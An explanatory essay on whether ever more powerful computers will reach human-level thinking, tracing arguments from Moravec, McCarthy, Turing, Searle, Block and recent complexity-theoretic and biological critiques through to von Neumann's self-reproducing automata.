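# Will sufficiently powerful computers reach human-level thinking?

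## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in humans. One of its oldest questions is whether computers will think as well as people once they are powerful enough. People who expect them to cite the brain, a physical object that thinks, and the long growth in the number of operations a computer performs per second. People who doubt it answer that what a machine can do depends on its program, and that a faster machine only finishes the same program sooner.

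Both sides use the main terms loosely, so they need defining. Computing power, or capacity, is how many operations a machine can perform per second and how much data it can store and move, whatever program it runs. The program is everything that determines what the hardware does, whether people wrote it or training produced it. Human-level thinking means doing the full range of intellectual tasks as well as a capable adult does.

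### The exchange of May 1976

Two researchers at Stanford debated the question in writing in May 1976. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) estimated that computers of the time had about a millionth of the processing power of an intelligent nervous system, and he blamed this gap for the disappointing progress of artificial intelligence. Octopuses and their relatives evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, and in birds, forebrain regions that mammals lack do the work of the mammalian cortex. Moravec reasoned that if intelligence evolved several times, engineers should be able to produce it too.

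He then drew an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, struggled to achieve it. He argued that "with enough power anything will fly," even a shingle, and that people can learn aerodynamics from a bad aeroplane once it is in the air. He also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but too slow to run, so researchers spent their effort looking for faster methods that might not exist.

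John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied within the month in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which doubted Moravec's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that even a billion times the processing power would produce human-level intelligence with the ideas then current in AI. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if they were programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in power that Moravec had asked for.

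These remarks are consistent, because whether a good program for a small machine exists is a separate question from how people are likely to find one. Someone can believe that 1976 hardware would be enough to run the finished program and also that nobody will find it without years of experiments on much bigger machines.

McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and supported this with arithmetic. By Moravec's estimates, human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to each picture, and Stanford's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million pixels. Processing one picture completely would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or a bit under two days. A newer model would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. McCarthy wrote that if anyone knew a brute-force solution to vision, Moravec should be able to demonstrate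 it, since he had already used several times that amount of computer time.

This argument works well against the brute-force claim. If a method lacks only speed, a slow machine with enough storage should still produce the result eventually, and Moravec's essay contains no such result. The argument is much weaker against the rest of his case, which rested on experiment. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can try very few ideas in a year. Moravec had argued that with more power, people could run competing schemes against each other, and the outcomes would suggest improvements that nobody would reach from first principles.

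McCarthy also disliked the appeal to animals. He thought that animals having nerve nets was no argument for building them, because evolution can reach only some of the designs open to an engineer. He added that he might have misunderstood the point.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Computers will think once they are powerful enough" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the argument comes from sliding between them:

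- The possibility claim: some program, on some large enough machine, would match human thinking.
- The sufficiency claim: enough computing power produces thinking by itself.
- The bottleneck claim: computing power is what holds AI back, and the programs will follow once the power is there.

McCarthy and Moravec agreed that human-level machine thinking is possible. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the proposal for the workshop that launched the field, starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, also grants that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform any cognitive task the brain can, and then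 asks how powerful they would need to be. He repeats several times that the right software may be very hard to create. Human-level machine thinking could be possible in principle even if nobody ever creates that software.

The claim that computing power alone is enough is the easiest to refute, because a payroll program would still only do payroll on a machine a million times faster. Critics of "raw power" often target this version, but Moravec did not hold it. His 1976 essay assumes that the machine he wanted, a large network of small processors, would also need suitable software. A whole section covers how to program it and sketches a variant of the language Lisp, additions to Algol and an operating system, though he admitted that these outlines were only partly worked out.

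Moravec explained his own view most clearly 22 years later, when others questioned him about a new paper. In that paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described AI performance as improving at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, asked whether he would then endorse firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous power overnight, but that under the circumstances of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He thought the programs would still take a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of trial and error, because evolution had needed at most about 10^18 survival experiments to produce natural intelligence, and engineers had already made much of the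 same progress.

Moravec also put numbers on a toy model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20, when an ordinary workstation becomes powerful enough. If their employer fires all but ten and buys each of those ten a supercomputer, they have enough computing power in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. So in his model, extra computing power helps little without enough people looking for programs. This is the bottleneck claim, and it means that computing power alone is not sufficient.

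Hanson's other objection, that Moravec's evidence might come from the cases that favored his claim, is better than the one about firing people. Progress had tracked machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided exactly those fields because they thought processing power limited progress there. They had chosen problems limited by how much knowledge the program contained, and there is no particular reason a faster chip should help with those.

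Moravec replied that most human competence is unconscious and needs both enormous processing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He seems to have conceded part of the point, since processing power alone does not supply the knowledge, and he expected a future robot industry to gather much of it. Hanson then asked for what economists call a production function, which here would give the rate of successful trials for a given machine power and number of researchers. Moravec's toy model did not contain one, and without it we cannot use the bottleneck claim to work out how much progress a given amount of extra power should produce.

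### What has to be true

Four assumptions stand behind the expectation that power will bring human-level thinking:

1. Thinking is computation, at least as far as performance goes, so that a suitable program would do it.
2. Capacity is one quantity, so that a brain and a computer have places on the same scale.
3. There is a capacity threshold on that scale, an amount of computing power or complexity at which human-level thinking appears.
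4. Somebody, or some automatic search, will find the right program.

Those who deny the claim usually assume that a machine can do only what people understand well enough to program into it.

The three claims depend on these assumptions to different degrees. The possibility claim requires little more than that thinking is computation. The sufficiency claim requires the strongest form of the threshold, where crossing it automatically produces thinking. The bottleneck claim requires only a weaker threshold, below which no practical program exists or nobody can find one, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the search for a program will succeed.

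"Thinking" here means performance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes two standard definitions of the field, McCarthy's and Marvin Minsky's, and both require machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Carlsmith likewise treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. A system that does this has performed the task whether or not it felt anything while reading, so human-level thinking in this sense leaves open whether the system is conscious.

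The common unit for this scale is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures the rate of work, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition system that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. A machine that performs 10^10 FLOP/s would need about a second to do this. A processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020 and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s would need about a ten-thousandth of a second if nothing else slowed it down.

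Training ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much as classifying one picture. At full speed, the same $10,000 processor would take about 28 hours to do the training. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a system by learning, while running compute is the power the finished system uses as it works. "Powerful enough" is therefore ambiguous, because a computer can have ample power to run a finished system and still be far too weak to produce one. Comparisons with the brain's operations per second bear most directly on running compute.

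Even with the unit settled, capacity is probably not a single quantity. A machine also has to store what it needs and move it to the right place in time, which is why Carlsmith calls computing power multidimensional. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have enough memory to store all the connection strengths, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moravec told Hanson that he met a similar difficulty in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second from it, compared with 20 million from the workstation on his desk.

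In 1976 Moravec had tried to define processing power independently of how a machine is built. The idea was that things which compute a lot change state in ways that are hard to predict. If a system can go to any of N next states, with probability p_i for state i and an expected time t_i for the transition, then its compute power is

CP = Σ (−p_i log₂ p_i) / t_i

in bits per second. A completely predictable device scores zero, and two independent machines score the sum of their separate scores. One odd consequence is that a device which emits pure noise scores very well, although nobody would say that it thinks.

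For the PDP-10, the formula gave at most 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this to 8.5 million by discounting sequences of instructions that differ only in their order, and to perhaps 10,000 for one user who shares the machine and runs an interpreted program, which the machine translates as it runs. The measure was meant to be independent of the program, yet on the same hardware it changed by a factor of several hundred once Moravec considered how people share and program the machine. Single-number comparisons still have some use, but a million-fold gap on such a scale could easily be ten or a hundred times larger or smaller.

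The claim also assumes that somebody will find the right program. People can write a program's steps themselves, such as the rule that every fourth year is a leap year except century years not divisible by 400, or they can write a training procedure that sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the system does. For example, nobody typed in the weights that ResNet-152 uses to tell a cat from a dog. Carlsmith counts trained models as software, and points out that training turns computation, data and other resources into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. This changes the bottleneck claim, because computing power mostly helped researchers test programs in Moravec's essay, whereas training uses it to make the program itself. Finding the right program therefore no longer depends only on people having the right ideas.

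### Fifty years on

McCarthy's view barely changed over half a century. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and small for many higher functions of the brain, but they said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, it shows that its designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires.

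McCarthy's opinion that a 1970s computer could run a human-level program is hard to refute. If nobody finds such a program, he can blame ignorance, and no result from larger machines proves that a small program does not exist. His account of what programs can do is easier to test. He held that computers had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities matched the mechanisms designers understood well enough to put in. He gave Go as an example of this lack of understanding. Human players split a position into parts, study each part and then work out how the parts interact. Programs could not do that and played very badly. Some ten years later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on about five million games against itself, and it became far stronger than any human without anyone programming in how people divide up a position.

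McCarthy expected that a "child machine" that learns from reading and experience would eventually work. But he thought that programs can learn only what their ways of representing facts allow, and that the learning systems of his time were very limited in this respect.

Moravec's view has many adherents. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025), who evaluates AI systems for a living, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. Albanie came to accept the view after working as a computer-vision researcher at Oxford, where he spent months designing network structures by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with vastly more training compute beat them. He sums up Moravec's answer as "it's the compute, stupid", but goes on to describe a narrower claim than the slogan suggests, that people should build systems that can discover strategies for themselves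 and then give them more compute. This still requires someone to build a system that can learn. His experience shows that scale beat hand design in one field, but not how much of the improvement came from the extra operations and how much from the data and methods that came with them.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, draws that distinction. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held what he had called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, which says that clever techniques do not matter very much and only a few things do. He recalled listing seven, starting with raw compute. The others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that stays useful as the system grows, and two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable.

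## Could any computer, however powerful, think as people do?

All seven items on Amodei's list presuppose that a computer can think. The main reason to believe it can comes from Alan Turing, a British mathematician who worked out what computers can and cannot do before anyone had built a modern one.

### What extra power changes

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. The table determines what the machine does, such as adding numbers or sorting them. Turing showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other. Its tape holds a coded copy of the other machine's table, followed by that machine's input, and it simulates that machine step by step. This property, called universality, means that one general computer can compute whatever any other can, given enough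 time and memory.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) illustrates the idea with a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds a lever, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A table with six entries gives the wheel's next position for every combination of current position and lever setting. A digital computer that stores the table can predict everything the wheel will do. It can do the same for any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, if it has enough memory for the description and works fast enough to keep up.

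Even a computer made of wheels has this ability. Charles Babbage designed one in the 1830s, the Analytical Engine, but never finished it. Turing estimated that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the electronic computer at Manchester. A calculation that took the Manchester computer an hour would have taken the Analytical Engine about four days, but with enough storage it would have reached the same answer.

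Extra power therefore allows faster and larger computations, but it does not add to the functions that a computer can compute. Some functions are beyond all computers. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A program D could then run H on D itself and do the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This proof does not depend on the computer's speed. It also applies to quantum computers, which would do certain calculations far faster than ordinary ones, because an ordinary computer can simulate them given enough time.

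If human thinking is computable, any general computer could in principle do it, given enough speed and memory and the right program. If it is not computable, more power will not help. Turing recast the question "Can machines think?" in similar terms, asking whether one particular computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could do well in his "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

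Turing expected the program to be the hard part. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he would have been surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough, because some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. (This comparison does not account for the billions of nerve cells working at the same time.) But he wrote only about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write 10^9 digits, even if they threw nothing away. McCarthy later held a similar opinion, that the hardware was adequate and the ideas were missing.

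People who think the brain's work is computable usually argue that the brain is a physical object, and that computers can simulate the known laws of physics as closely as anyone likes. But the nervous system changes continuously, whereas a digital computer jumps between separate states. Turing agreed that a small error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference to what follows. He argued that a computer could still perform as well as a continuous system without duplicating it, and gave the example of the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of the time. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure the analyser would print for pi. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

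### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and mathematicians have used a theorem of logic to argue that thinking is not computable. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, so that its rules neither prove nor disprove them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. A computer that prints theorems according to fixed rules amounts to a formal system, so Gödel's theorem limits what it can print. Turing discussed the objection in 1950, the philosopher John Lucas gave it its best-known form in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It goes like this:

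1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can prove. Call its formal system F.
2. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
3. If F is consistent, then F cannot prove G, and so G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and therefore knows that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

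Since F could be any program, the conclusion would be that no computer can match the mathematician at any speed.

The argument fails at step 4. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can also prove that conditional statement. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician has to know that F is consistent to conclude that G is true. Nobody is in a position to know this about a system that captures all of their mathematical reasoning. They have never seen it written out, and careful people have been wrong about much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they were inconsistent.

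Turing replied more simply that mathematicians have proved that each particular machine has limits, but nobody has proved that the human intellect has none. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine gives an answer that we know must be wrong. But people often give wrong answers too, and being right where one machine is wrong does not make us superior to all machines, since another may answer that question correctly.

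Penrose accepted that if thinking is not computable, some physical process in the brain must be impossible for any computer to simulate. He looked for that process in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics and gravity. No experiment has found such a process. If one did exist, engineers might still build a device that uses it, though it would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

Arguments of this type depend heavily on the demand for perfect reliability, as a recent theorem shows. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) calls a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it does not fail on problems that people can provably solve. The paper proves that an accurate and trusted system cannot be human-level at checking programs, at planning, or at working out whether one point in a network is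 reachable from another. People who trust the system can use its accuracy as a premise in their own proofs, much as Lucas's mathematician uses the consistency of F. The theorem does not apply to systems that are sometimes wrong, as people are. Turing expected any machine that learns to be fallible, because it must be able to unlearn what it has learned.

### Behaviour without understanding

Lucas and Penrose claim that people can do something no computer can. According to several other well-known objections, a computer might do everything a person does but would not understand or feel anything while doing it. Even if these other objections are right about consciousness or understanding, they do not make human-level performance any less possible.

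The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that we could not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people politely assume that others think. Examiners also use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote, and Turing saw no reason to refuse a machine the same test. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game.

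John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the most famous version of the objection. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the characters the rules call for, and passes them back. The people outside think the answers come from a native speaker. The man has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

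The standard answer, known as the systems reply, is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored information, not the man, who only plays the part of the processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply respond that a man who executes a program in his head may have no access to what that program understands, just as he has no access to most of what his brain does when he recognises a face. The two sides agree about how the room behaves but disagree about whether understanding consists in a certain organisation of processes or needs something that only brains, or things with the same causal powers, can produce.

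Speed matters more to the thought experiment than it first seems. If one good answer takes 10^14 simple operations and the man performs one every second, he would finish his first reply after about three million years. In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated the point with a man waving a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, which are what light consists of, but he waves it far too slowly to light the room. An onlooker would be wrong to conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. This does not refute Searle, but it suggests that we should be careful with intuitions about a process we imagine running billions of times too slowly.

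In 1999, Searle applied his argument to computing power in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to become conscious as they grew more powerful. Searle replied that more power only lets a computer manipulate more symbols, and do so faster. If a thousand steps of symbol manipulation involve no understanding, he argued, neither do a trillion. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A man in a room could follow Deep Blue's program without knowing that the symbols stood for chess pieces. This is a fair objection to the idea that speed alone creates a mind, but it doesn't help predict what computers will be able to do, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it understood chess.

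In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine with enough memory to hold every sensible conversation up to an hour long, each written in advance by programmers. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person for an hour, but Block holds that it has no intelligence of its own, since it only plays back what the programmers thought of. Turing had mentioned a smaller version of this device, a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet from time to time.

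The table would be impossibly large. Suppose the interrogator types only a hundred words in the hour and has ten sensible choices for each word. The machine then needs replies for 10^100 different conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he only needed it to be conceivable, because he wanted to show that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence and that how a system produces the behaviour also matters. His example is less relevant to machines that people can build. It replaces almost the whole program with storage, as exhaustive search replaces it with time, and no physical computer has that much storage. Any real machine that holds a good conversation for an hour must construct most of its replies by some more compact method, and that method might well count as thinking.

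The most recent version of the objection appeals to biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. People can copy a program from one computer to another because the program and the hardware are separate. Seth thinks a brain has no such clean separation, because a nerve cell's activity is inseparable from its chemistry and from the work of keeping itself alive. He traces conscious experience to the way an organism regulates its own body. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and by the same reasoning a computer that simulated these processes would not be alive.

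Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Their standard reply is a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person talks and acts as before and reports no change. If consciousness needs living cells, it must either vanish at one particular replacement or fade away while the person sincerely insists that everything is normal. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. A defender of the biological view can answer that the story assumes what is in dispute, because perhaps only a living cell could do everything a nerve cell does.

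Seth separates intelligence from consciousness, so on his view a computer could become very capable without feeling anything. The biological view would limit performance only if some task required consciousness. Anyone arguing that would have to name the task and explain why no unconscious process could do it.

### Models that nobody can build

Critics who make another pair of arguments accept that the brain is physical, but say that nobody will be able to obtain a program that thinks, even with plenty of computing power.

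Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-level general intelligence, is mathematically impossible, whatever the computer's speed or hardware. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a complex system that keeps evolving, depends on context and never settles into a stable set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so in their view no program can reproduce their behavior.

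The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument rests on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so we can learn what to expect from a long enough record of the past. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but the typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average is roughly 130 times the starting stake, but a player who won half the rounds has about half a per cent of it left.

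Machine learning estimates future error from error on past examples, and the theory behind this assumes that past and future examples come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic, so the situations a system meets will always differ from those in its training data. Good training results therefore guarantee nothing. They are right about the lack of a guarantee, but a method can still work without one. People also have only finite experience and no guarantee that they will cope with something new, yet they often do.

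Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to the argument from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and some people infer that a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that it would help only someone who already had the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean the quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them, which nobody can measure. They add that even an exact simulation would give only one possible history of one brain.

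So the physical argument shows at most that a suitable program exists, and copying a brain particle by particle is not a practical way to get it. Other ways may still work. Turing's computer could give the right sort of answer about pi without a model of the differential analyser's moving parts. A trained language model likewise contains no description of anybody's brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such models are computable partial models, which get syntax mostly right, for example. It is still disputed how much of human performance partial models can cover, and ergodicity does not settle that in advance.

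### Is learning to think intractable?

Even if a program that thinks as people do exists, it may be too hard to find. A well-known theorem states that a neural network with enough units in a single internal layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

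Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n, such as n² or n³. For many problems, every known method can take exponentially many steps. If a method takes 2^n steps, a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second needs about one second when n is 60 and about 40,000 years when n is 100. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits of input in the same time. If learning to think were a problem like this, Moravec's million-fold increase would hardly matter.

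In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that it is computationally intractable to produce a program that thinks as people do by learning from examples of human behaviour. They grant that human cognition is computation, so that a suitable program exists. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to produce one this way. Her data contain no errors, she can sample without bias, and she may use any learning method, existing or yet to be invented.

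Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, chance gives 1 per cent, and the program has to beat that by a non-negligible margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but her probability of success must be non-negligible in the same sense. According to the theorem, no tractable method can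 meet even these very weak requirements.

The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples that pair a string x with a single bit y, along with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard, which means that it has no fast solution unless a whole class of notoriously difficult problems does too, and almost no computer scientist expects that. The rest of the proof works by contradiction:

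1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so M cannot exist.

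Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model language, perception and reasoning separately and then combine them, they would have a fast way to model the whole mind, which the theorem excludes.

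In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out the flaw in step 2. The distribution of examples is introduced as a record of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, and step 5 would then yield no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every function of this general kind, but researchers had known this in essence since the 1980s.

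He shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with image recognition in the proof. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would also show that a computer cannot learn to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones. Computers do learn these things, so the proof cannot establish its claim about human behaviour.

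Real data have structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Photographs contain objects made of parts, and a record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess. A learner can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, that suits this structure. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across an image, which makes them unusually easy to train on photographs.

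The same gap between the worst case and the usual case appears in an older result about neural networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tiny network, with two internal units and one output, has any weights that classify a given set of examples correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns the worst possible sets of examples and does not make every practical case hard. The theorem does show that we can't generally expect a training method to find good weights just because they exist.

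Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how hard the real task is, because actual engineers have worse data than Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that their model makes the problem easier in some ways but harder in another, since Ingenia's method has to cope with every distribution and a real engineer's method does not. Because the modelled task may therefore be harder than the real one, the theorem does not establish a lower bound on the real task's difficulty.

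Another difficulty is that the theorem measures success by resemblance to human behaviour, which human-level performance does not require. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, had no human games to copy. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that the systems people build will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but these can still be a small share of all situations. There are 2^100 possible situations described by 100 bits, so a system that handles 99 per cent of them correctly still fails in about 10^28.

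One way to repair the proof might be to use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some, such as those behind secure codes, whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. People have little working memory and usually carry out long algorithms on paper. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps, and if the data omit them, the problem may be hard only because of that omission. A successful repair would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that covers learners whose biases happen to suit that behaviour.

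Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable, and he accepts that people may never discover the right biases for learning the whole range of human thought. But no theorem shows that such biases do not exist.

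## Is there a critical size at which thinking begins?

The theorems about learning don't settle whether anyone will find a program that thinks as people do. Some people expect the search to be easy, because thinking will appear by itself once a machine is large or complicated enough. Two founders of computing described critical sizes of roughly this kind around 1950, but neither claimed that size alone produces thought.

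### Machines that build machines

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1966) concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which they can build machines that are equally complicated or more so. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and that any machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it plus rules for putting it together. This suggests that machines can build only simpler machines, but living things have descended from ancestors far simpler than they are.

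He presented the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The recording was bad and he never edited the typescript, so some of the wording comes from his editor, Arthur Burks.

The mechanism works like this. Imagine a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut, and simple logical switches. It catches parts as they drift past, tests what they are and assembles them. It also carries a description, a chain of parts that encodes building instructions in the way a punched tape would. The machine has three components:

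- The constructor, A, follows a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes A and B work in turn, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.

None of these components can reproduce itself. The constructor (A) needs a description as complicated as its product, so it adds no complexity, and the copier (B) only duplicates what already exists. But a machine that combines them with the controller (C) can reproduce if it carries a description of all three, written φ(A + B + C). The controller has B copy the description, has A build a new A + B + C from one copy, and attaches another copy to the result. The offspring can then reproduce in the same way. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier treats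 it as a string and copies it without interpreting it.

A machine can also build one more complicated than itself. If A + B + C receives the description φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any other device, it builds a machine that can reproduce and also do whatever D does. A random change to the description of D gives the offspring a different device, D′, which it passes on to its own offspring. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. A line of such machines could therefore become more complicated over the generations without anyone redesigning them.

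Von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts was "in the millions" if there were one or two dozen simple kinds of part. He admitted that he had no good estimate and that the number depends on how one defines a part. His later design consists of squares on a grid, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says that a machine and its description would take up about 200,000 of them. The first computer implementation of the design, somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995.

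A heap of a million loose girders and switches would not reproduce. Von Neumann wrote that above the critical size, machine-building can become explosive "if properly arranged", and most of his machine's complexity lies in that arrangement and in the machine's description of itself.

Von Neumann's threshold is also about evolution, not thought. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) stresses that copying alone was not the goal, since a growing crystal copies itself without being very complex. Von Neumann wanted to find the minimum complexity for machines that inherit changes and can keep growing more complex.

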